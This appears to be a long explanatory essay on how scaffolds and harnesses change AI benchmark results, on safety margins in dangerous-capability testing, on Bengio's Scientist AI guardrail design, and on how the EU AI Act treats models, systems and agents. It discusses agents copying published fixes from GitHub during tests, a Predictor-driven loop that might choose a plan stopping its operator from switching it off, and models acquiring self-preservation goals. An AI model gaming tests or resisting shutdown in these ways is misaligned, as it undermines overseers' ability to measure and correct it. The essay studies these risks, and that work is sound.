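Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The cost per answer varied much more, but someone who needs only a few answers can afford to pay 200 times the usual price. Many more people can therefore enhance a frontier model than can train one.

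This is awkward for laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, such as the EU AI Act with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Consider a model trained with 4×10²⁴ operations. If an enhancement has a gain of 5 on some benchmark, the model performs on that benchmark like one trained with

5 × 4×10²⁴ = 2×10²⁵

operations, which is twice the threshold. Even if the fine-tuning uses 1% of the original compute, the total rises only to 4.04×10²⁴, well below the threshold. Any gain above 2.5 would be enough to produce this mismatch.

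Extra training compute tends to improve a model across many tasks, while most enhancements help with only a few, so the enhanced model is not equivalent to the larger one in general. But a regulator worried about one dangerous task may not be much reassured by the model's mediocre performance on the others.

Davidson and colleagues have limited confidence in their individual estimates. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors had reasons to choose tests that made their methods look good. Some of the larger models in the comparisons were undertrained for their size, which makes the enhancements look better than they were. The measure also becomes unreliable when extra training barely improves a score, because even a modest enhancement then seems equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. One calculation gives a gain of 1.2 million for careful fine-tuning combined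 with majority voting on a mathematics test. They describe some of the estimates in that set as implausibly high.

A more basic problem with the measure is that a bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match a scaffolded one on tasks that require those actions. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many scaffolds. They do give one for LATS, because bare models can also attempt the programming test. The gains from different enhancements probably cannot be multiplied together, since two techniques may fix the same weakness.

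The figures are now out of date because developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, so asking for it no longer produces that gain. The general argument has held up better, as later comparisons of a single model in several scaffolds show.

### From 2.7% to 28.3%

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, varied widely with the scaffold. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text for the prompt, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A tester who had only the first scaffold could have concluded that GPT-4 was almost useless for repairing real software. The scores come from a public leaderboard where teams submit their own systems, not from a controlled experiment, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute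 to chance.

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its own risk assessments to track how well models could act autonomously. It concluded that assessors need to consider enhancements that outsiders might add to a model.

Flaws in the tests also made models look worse. Some repair tasks had vague descriptions, and others had checks that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI hired software developers to screen the tasks and, with the benchmark's creators, released a cleaner set of 500. GPT-4o, in its best scaffold, solved 33.2% of the cleaner set, compared with 16% of the original. A claim that a model cannot do something can therefore be wrong because of a bad test, even with an excellent scaffold.

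### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit separate from the Alignment Research Center. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. Human testers could solve every game. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

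In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's new model two scores, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, were as follows, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

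| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Adapter's lead | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points | $41,000 | $19,000 |
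| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the rows give a fairer comparison. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so chance may explain some oddities, such as the lower score at low effort than at none. But the adapter scored more than 35 points higher and cost less at every setting.

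The harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. The standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every developer's models. It lets the model carry written notes forward but does not preserve the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a condensed version (compaction).

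OpenAI had explained why this matters two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done surprisingly badly on the benchmark. OpenAI's staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

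With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (units of text the model produces). OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and used the post to recommend its own programming interface to customers. But its explanation fits what ARC Prize later found with Astra, including the lower costs, since a model that can build on its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

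### Which score belongs to the model?

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games with that harness. It uses the adapter to show how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each.

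The 62.7% score would be the wrong figure for a claim about what Astra cannot do. The adapter contains no hints about the games and relies on features that OpenAI offers its customers, so an assessor who wants to know what a malicious customer could achieve should use at least the higher score. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with a competitor's model, provided that model also ran in the standard harness.

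People almost immediately confused scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 99.9% as Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between that figure and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had itself published the comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement, and most of it presumably comes from the new model.

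A developer would usually prefer a high score in a launch announcement and a low one in a safety report, and it can get both by using a different harness for each. This is a good reason to ask which harness each document used, but it does not show that OpenAI chose one for that purpose. Its 2024 post argued that risk assessments should take the best outside scaffolds into account, which is the less convenient position for a developer.

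Some harnesses build human knowledge of the task into the system. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1% came from the strategy that people had designed for the game. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the programmers' ingenuity.

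Other cases are less clear. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then extended it to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools. But Astra wrote the game-specific software itself, and that ability seems to be what matters if somebody asks whether it could automate a similar task at work, where it would have a code interpreter.

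Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The vendor's own result is unverified, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gain, but it gives some idea of how quickly outsiders try to beat a published limit.

### Do scaffolds matter less for newer models?

Several careful comparisons have found that changing the scaffold makes very little difference. METR (2026) examined the complaint that its simple scaffolds understate what models can do compared with heavily developed commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

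METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

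The commercial products' performance may have suffered because they are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there. METR also had to adapt the products to its test system, and it thought small improvements, such as prompts not to give up early, could raise their performance moderately. It quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, but this barely changed the result.

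In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard repair tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating the run. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved between 36 and 38 of the tasks in every harness.

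That result casts doubt on some of the smaller gains in the literature, because most studies run each combination only once, but it does not rule out all of them. With one small model, the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks. This deficit coincided with responses being cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode did not continue. With another model, OpenCode led one of its rivals by 14 points on the hard tasks. A tester who chose the best harness for one model could therefore be using the worst one for another.

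Liu and Han also had to discard their early runs because the agents had web access. In 71% of those runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Here web access, a permission that belongs to the deployed system, affected the test more obviously than the harness design did.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise reports that the scaffold mainly changed the cost for three open-weight models. One of them, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

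Older models seem to have depended more on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench scores that range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Claude range mixes two versions of the model, so the scaffold may account for less than the full 4.4-point spread. By July 2025, SWE-bench reported 65% on the Verified set with a 100-line scaffold.

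Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found a similar decline for repair tasks but not for the harder work of writing whole programs. On SWE-bench Verified, the OpenHands scaffold improved on a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. They also tested ten open-weight models on ProgramBench, which requires an agent to write a program that behaves like an existing one. On this benchmark, an elaborate harness helped the strongest models most and weaker models little. Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.8.

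Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained specifically on repair tasks, which would make them depend less on a scaffold. Writing a whole program takes much longer and leaves more of the planning to the agent. The same is true of many tasks that worry safety researchers, such as keeping a copy of a model running on a stolen server. So the small differences on repair benchmarks are probably a poor guide to how much a scaffold could add to a dangerous capability.

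Hu and colleagues' tests of single components also help explain the ARC-AGI-3 results. When they added context compression to a minimal harness for ProgramBench, the two models' scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points, whereas OpenAI found that compaction helped on ARC-AGI-3. This may be because the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had been deleting old messages, so a summary preserved more information, while the minimal harness had kept the entire history, so a summary lost some.

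Training a model to use tools can also make it depend more on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness removed.

Training for tool use therefore seems to reduce how much an elaborate scaffold can add, at least on familiar tasks, while still allowing a badly matched one to greatly reduce performance. METR found no real difference between good scaffolds, but ARC Prize found an enormous difference between a harness that kept the model's reasoning and one that did not. For newer models, testers may need to worry less about a hobbyist getting better results with a clever scaffold, and more about whether their own harness prevents the model from working as its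 developer trained it to.

This is only a tendency. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about a harness for small models, cites a preregistered comparison in which the scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven harnesses, found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses when a task score of 0.8 was enough to pass, but not when only full marks counted.

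Scaffolds can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a test of banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. A Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. For one DeepSeek model, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that the harness's effect varies by model fell just short of statistical significance, but the Qwen result shows that saying a model follows rules, like saying it cannot do a task, can be incomplete without specifying the harness.

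### Margins and repeat tests

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommend leaving a safety margin for later improvements, which means introducing protections before the model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous.

Under its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts, and considered a threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks.

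The right margin depends on how much the model will improve before the next test. Suppose a developer thinks a task becomes dangerous once a model succeeds half the time. To allow for a threefold improvement, the developer has to act when the success rate reaches about 17%. To allow for a tenfold improvement, it has to act at 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games roughly tripled with two settings, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite differed tenfold between scaffolds, and METR's comparison found no clear improvement. These benchmark scores do not translate directly into success rates on a dangerous task, but they suggest that no single margin suits every model and test. The compute-equivalent gain often has no meaningful value for agent scaffolds, so it cannot be used to set the margin either.

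A developer can rely less on the margin if it tests again. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, called for evaluations as often as needed to detect any non-trivial change in capability. This included changes after training, when somebody might connect the model to external systems. The developer still has to decide which changes are trivial and notice scaffolds that other people have built.

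Repeat tests also need a benchmark that still measures capability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned the benchmark it had helped to clean up, because models had increasingly been exposed to its contents, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. After such a change, a developer cannot directly compare the new score with the old one to see whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

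METR put a more specific limit on one of its judgements, concluding that GPT-5 and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to pose certain risks, including a model replicating itself without permission. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether this conclusion still applied. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and found no changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances (roughly, what the system has the means to do) that were critical to these risks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, so readers depend on both organisations for the details.

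METR's condition usefully mentions affordances, which a new scaffold can change while the weights stay the same. If a company gives the same model a bank account and lets it run for a week, the condition gives a reason to reconsider the earlier conclusion. A rule that applies only to new training runs would not cover this change.

How long a claim about a model stays reliable varies, and a claim can be out of date from the start. GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score understated what people could get from the model in ChatGPT and Codex, where OpenAI already used both of the settings missing from the official test. But METR's results suggest that a claim based on several good scaffolds may still hold, with little change, after the next commercial release.

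A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, look for new scaffolds, and restrict access if a repeat test goes badly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such monitoring could reduce the need for a large margin. Once the developer releases the weights, it cannot monitor private copies or withdraw them, so the original margin has to cover whatever people build with the model for as long as they use it.

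## Scientist AI: a model designed not to be an agent

Developers built most of the models discussed so far to act or to help someone who does. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful model that has no goals, so that "this is not an agent" would be true because of how it was trained, not just because nobody had found the right scaffold yet. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, with $30 million in funding according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

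A language model first learns to imitate text by people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio and his co-authors think either stage could give the model goals that nobody chose, such as preserving itself. Scientist AI is an attempt to keep goals out of the part of the system that does the calculating. Karnofsky's tool AI left the acting to people, but he said little about how to keep the calculating part free of goals.

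### From observations to probabilities

The design has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is. For example, a hospital might ask whether a new drug will damage patients' livers.

1. The system records where each claim came from. If an article calls the drug safe, the record is "the article claimed that the drug is safe". Whether the drug really is safe becomes a hypothesis, and its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody wrote the article.
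2. The world model proposes theories about causes and effects. It gives more weight to a theory that predicts the data well and takes few words to describe. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.
3. The inference machine receives a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability of *Y*.

With *D* for the data and *T* for a theory, that probability is

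P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*),

where the sum runs over all theories. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a 40% chance of liver damage while the other gives 2%, the answer is 21%. Ordinary training might settle on the second theory alone and report 2%.

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. It can train on cases simulated from the world model, much as AlphaGo improved by playing games generated from the rules of Go. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network's estimate closer to the one correct probability. They acknowledge that researchers had so far used the methods they have in mind only for short theories in narrow fields.

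### Which parts of agency does the design remove?

Bengio and his co-authors describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of human control, so removing one should prevent most such cases. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, restricts the affordances, and is supposed to have no goal-directedness.

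The restriction on affordances is simple, since the system can only output probabilities. It also has little freedom in choosing them, because a well-formed question has one correct answer given the data and the initial weights. (A question that assumes something impossible has no such answer, because the calculation divides by zero, so the system should reject it.)

Removing goals is harder. A classifier that learns to estimate probabilities from observations has no preference about what it observes, but it gains one if training artificially gives one class double weight. For Scientist AI, developers would fix the dataset in advance and never reward the network for what happens after it answers. The network would keep no memory between questions, so it would have nowhere to store a plan. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes any opportunity for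 the network to influence events through its answer.

The rule about rewards matters most in deciding where to draw the boundary. In the shop example, the model together with its training process counted as an agent because training favoured orders that filled the shelf. Scientist AI's training does not favour any answer for its effect on the world, so including the training process does not make it an agent in the same way. The training process arguably still pursues a low error score, but only by changing the network's own parameters. If developers instead rewarded long-run accuracy in the real world, the system could score well by making the world more predictable, one of the dangers Bengio and colleagues describe.

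### The argument for the predictor alone

LawZero's later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), tries to make this case mathematically. In its design, the Predictor returns probabilities. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements that help with a hard question, as a proof sketch helps a mathematician. The Scaffold is ordinary code that sends questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. The safety argument covers only the Predictor.

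The Predictor's training has to be "consequence-invariant". Roughly, this means that if the data and initial weights do not distinguish between the outcomes an answer might lead to, swapping those outcomes should make no difference to training. In the paper's example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, in a direction that depends partly on the published prediction. An invariant Predictor that pushes the point towards +5 from one side of 0 must push it towards −5 from the other, so it cannot steer the point to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this exception, and also that outsiders can hardly verify consequence-invariance by asking a finished model questions. To check a claim of non-agency, they would need to see how the developer trained the model.

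The main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it, with a check on its answers, raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Group all possible Predictors by how large their training error is. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

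P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues think *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. They imagine a Predictor checking the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

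The caveat matters because a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. If the Predictor wrongly learned that encouraging people to avoid their friends is harmless, it could approve thousands of bad replies without anything that looks like a plan. *R* might then be far larger than the example suggests. If the false belief came from the data, even a perfect Predictor would share it, and the theorem would not help. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

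They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. This is plausible, but it is an assumption, and the proof from it takes only a few lines of algebra. Nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice, so the theorem gives no figure for the actual risk. They propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

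The step that separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true" is a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. The proposal also assumes that a network can learn the distinction in fields with few verified facts, and leaves this for experiments to validate. No one has tested whether a Predictor trained this way at the scale of the leading models would stay free of goals and be accurate enough to be useful. According to TRT World, Bengio's plan at the launch was to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at that scale.

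### A predictor that checks another agent

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail on other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the action would increase the probability of specified harms, and blocks the action if the increase is too large.

The combination contains an agent, since the check is attached to one. But even without that agent, the Predictor and its check come close to being an agent themselves. Together they release or withhold an answer depending on what they predict it will cause. Their choice changes if the consequences change, which looks a lot like Kenton and colleagues' criterion for agency, with avoiding harm as the goal. Bengio and colleagues call the guarded system "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They defend it by saying that its goal is in code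 people can audit and that the Predictor itself still has no goal.

Self-fulfilling predictions show how the design moves a choice from one component to another. Suppose a bank's customers will stay calm if the system publishes a 5% chance of a run on the bank, but will rush to withdraw their money if it publishes 90%. Either prediction could come true. The worry in 2025 was that the AI might pick between such answers for reasons of its own. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the system published each number, and the Scaffold picks a number by written rules, such as preferring the less harmful one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, a paper on this problem, also places the choice in the Scaffold rather than the Predictor. So the Predictor avoids making the choice partly because the design assigns it to the Scaffold.

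Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that more research was needed to know whether a guardrail could make a powerful agent completely safe, especially one that hides its goals, and that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. The 2026 paper adds that many individually acceptable answers could together cause serious harm, so developers must examine the whole deployment as well as each decision. It also treats withholding an answer as the safe option, but this may be wrong for an agent halfway through a task, which needs some other safe fallback. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

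### Researchers who act on the answers

The first use that Bengio and his co-authors suggest is scientific research. Scientist AI would propose experiments that are likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the system would then revise its theories and propose more experiments.

This loop has the goal of reducing uncertainty, and it adapts to what it finds. The researchers supply the actions. If the boundary includes them, the whole is an agent, as we would expect of a system that includes people. Bengio and colleagues grant that a system that only answers questions may also count as an agent acting indirectly, because its users act on its answers. They regard this as dangerous if the system has goals of its own, which the training is meant to prevent.

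Whether the deployed system acts as an agent also depends on how much the researchers decide for themselves. A team that discusses every proposal and rejects half of them is using a tool in Karnofsky's sense. If the laboratory connects the system to a robot that runs the top-ranked experiment every night, the deployed system acts by itself, though the Predictor is unchanged. The part that proposes experiments is also a little closer to having a goal than the part that answers questions, because developers would train it to favour informative experiments. The authors warn that such a system might try to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding experiments that involve such tampering and checking each proposal for harm.

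### Asking which action would work

The shop from the first section shows how little code it takes to turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose the shopkeeper replaces the language model with a Predictor. Every evening, a program asks it how likely the shelf is to hold 20 units tomorrow if the shop orders nothing, one unit, two units and so on. The program then places the order with the highest probability,

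*a** = argmax P(goal | action *a*, record so far),

and adds the delivery to the record. Like the language model with a delivery log, it orders less once the record shows that the supplier has started sending packs of two.

This loop meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion, although the Predictor has no preference for a full shelf. The goal comes from the question, the memory from the record, and the ability to act from the supplier account. The design had removed goals and most affordances but kept intelligence, which is far more expensive to build. The shopkeeper restored both missing parts in an afternoon.

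The loop could be dangerous with a more ambitious goal. If asked how to keep the shelf full for a year, a very capable Predictor might correctly give the highest probability to a plan that stops the shopkeeper from turning the program off. The Predictor would have no desire to survive, but a program that carried out the best plan would act as if it had one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back this kind of risk even though nobody trained the system with a reward.

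The Scientist AI paper itself raises the objection that a user could, deliberately or by accident, keep asking the model what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have a program carry out the answers. The paper's replies to this objection all depend on who controls the deployment.

| Reply | What it assumes about control |
|---|---|
| Another copy of Scientist AI checks questions and answers, and the system withholds the risky ones | The operator installs the check, and users cannot remove it |
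| The Predictor keeps no memory between questions | Nobody feeds earlier answers and results back into it |
| Users can ask about a world in which the answer has no influence | The operator controls the questions, and nobody executes the answers automatically |
| Any agency belongs in explicit, audited code | The operator writes that code and lets auditors inspect it |
| Security measures, laws and treaties restrict misuse | Someone protects the weights, and governments can enforce the rules |

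The first four replies work only with a cooperative operator. If someone steals the weights, or LawZero publishes them, anyone with a copy can omit the check and write the loop. Even an honest company would feel the competitive pressure Gwern described to remove people from the decision process. Bengio does not claim the design solves this. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports him as saying that even a safe method could be misused in the wrong hands, which is partly why LawZero recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values. Those recruits can influence what LawZero does with its own models but cannot stop another organisation from using the published method.

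The objection shows that people can make an agent out of Scientist AI, but not that this agent would be as dangerous as one built on an ordinary language model. In the shop's loop, anyone who reads the program can see the goal, whereas a language model might also have acquired goals that nobody wrote down. An honest Predictor would also answer truthfully if somebody asked whether a plan would disable the off switch. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, could be a good starting point for building safer agents. This seems right to me as a matter of engineering if the Predictor works as intended, but someone has to ask about the off switch and act on the answer.

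### When "non-agentic" would mislead

LawZero's claim is narrow, but the 2026 paper states the boundary and gives reasons for it. The paper examines whether training has given a model hidden goals, and the Predictor is the right place to look for them. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, agents built on the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors. According to the abstract, the guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system. The boundary fits the paper's purpose, even if the argument inside it turns out to be wrong.

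Short descriptions make it easier to miss which parts of the system are non-agentic. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) has the heading "A scientist, not an agent", but then explains that separate code handles actions such as searching and using tools. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes "a non-agentic AI built to watch, judge, and block" other models. "Non-agentic" describes the Predictor, which can estimate the risk of an action but cannot block anything. The Scaffold does the blocking. Nothing suggests that the publication meant to mislead, but a reader could easily conclude that the entire guardrail is non-agentic.

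The same words would be more seriously misleading if a company put the Predictor in a laboratory robot that chooses and runs its own experiments, then told an insurer that its AI was non-agentic by design.

The claim that the system is not an agent can also mislead when the boundary is drawn correctly but the claim is applied to the wrong model. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build guardrails by fine-tuning existing language models, which have already learned to imitate people. The full design avoids this by training a Predictor from scratch. A fine-tuned guardrail may be useful, and experiments on it could provide evidence about the new training method, but the argument that the Predictor has no goals would not apply to it.

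## The EU AI Act: duties for models and duties for systems

LawZero could choose which component its claim covered. Companies that sell AI in the European Union have less choice, because the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems. A company's duties therefore depend on whether its product counts as a model or a system. The Act has no legal category for agents, so whether the product counts as an agent doesn't directly affect those duties.

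### Where the Act draws the line

Article 3(1) of the Act, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system has explicit or implicit objectives, operates with "varying levels of autonomy", and may or may not adapt after deployment.

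Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. The Act doesn't define AI models in general or impose duties on the makers of narrow models, so a model that only reads X-rays falls under the Act through the system that contains it.

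Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that contains a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. An ordinary chatbot fits this definition. A program that uses the same model only to sort invoices is an AI system but probably not a general-purpose one, because the test in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 100* is whether the whole system can serve several purposes.

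In the e-mail assistant from the first section, everything around the model is part of the AI system. The Act has no separate category for a model with a scaffold. It treats the user as outside the system, but gives the legal role of deployer to anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless they use it for personal, non-professional purposes.

### Who has which duties?

The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. One company can be the provider of both. A company cannot avoid the duties for models by selling only finished products, because building its model into a system and selling the system also places the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

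Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies.

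Duties for systems depend on what the system is for. The main ones are as follows.

| What the company supplies or uses | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Model provider | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | All of the above, plus model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
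| High-risk system, such as one for border control | System provider | Risk management, logs, data governance, human oversight, registration, instructions for deployers |
| Chatbot or generator of content | System provider and deployer | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, making generated content detectable, disclosing its use |
| Most other systems | Nobody | None |

The Act also prohibits some uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Providers of free and open-source models may skip some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission says that when it proposed the law, officials expected about 85% of AI systems to fall in the last row of the table.

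### Agents have no category of their own

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its help desk for companies, says that the existing definitions are enough to cover agents. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it typically counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission says it cannot be more precise because people use "agent" for different things, and it describes its thinking as preliminary.

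It counts an agent as a system simply because the agent has an interface, which a chatbot that waits for every message also has. The loop that turned GPT-4 into Auto-GPT is not part of the reason.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice by legislators, who wanted definitions that would survive changes in technology. They describe an agent as an AI system that plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps on its own, changes things outside itself and adjusts to the results. When an agent is built on another company's model, regulators therefore have to deal with both the model and the system, each with its own responsible company. Nannini and colleagues think an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. They think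 its design reveals little about that position, because most commercial agents have roughly the same design. An agent that answers customers' questions mainly has to meet transparency rules, while a similar one that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

Readers have to infer from the Act whether an AI system or model is an agent, and the inference can go either way. Recital 97 supports the claim that a model is not an agent only with the added premise, absent from the recital, that an agent has to act on its surroundings. Given that premise, a model without an interface would not be an agent, because it cannot affect anything.

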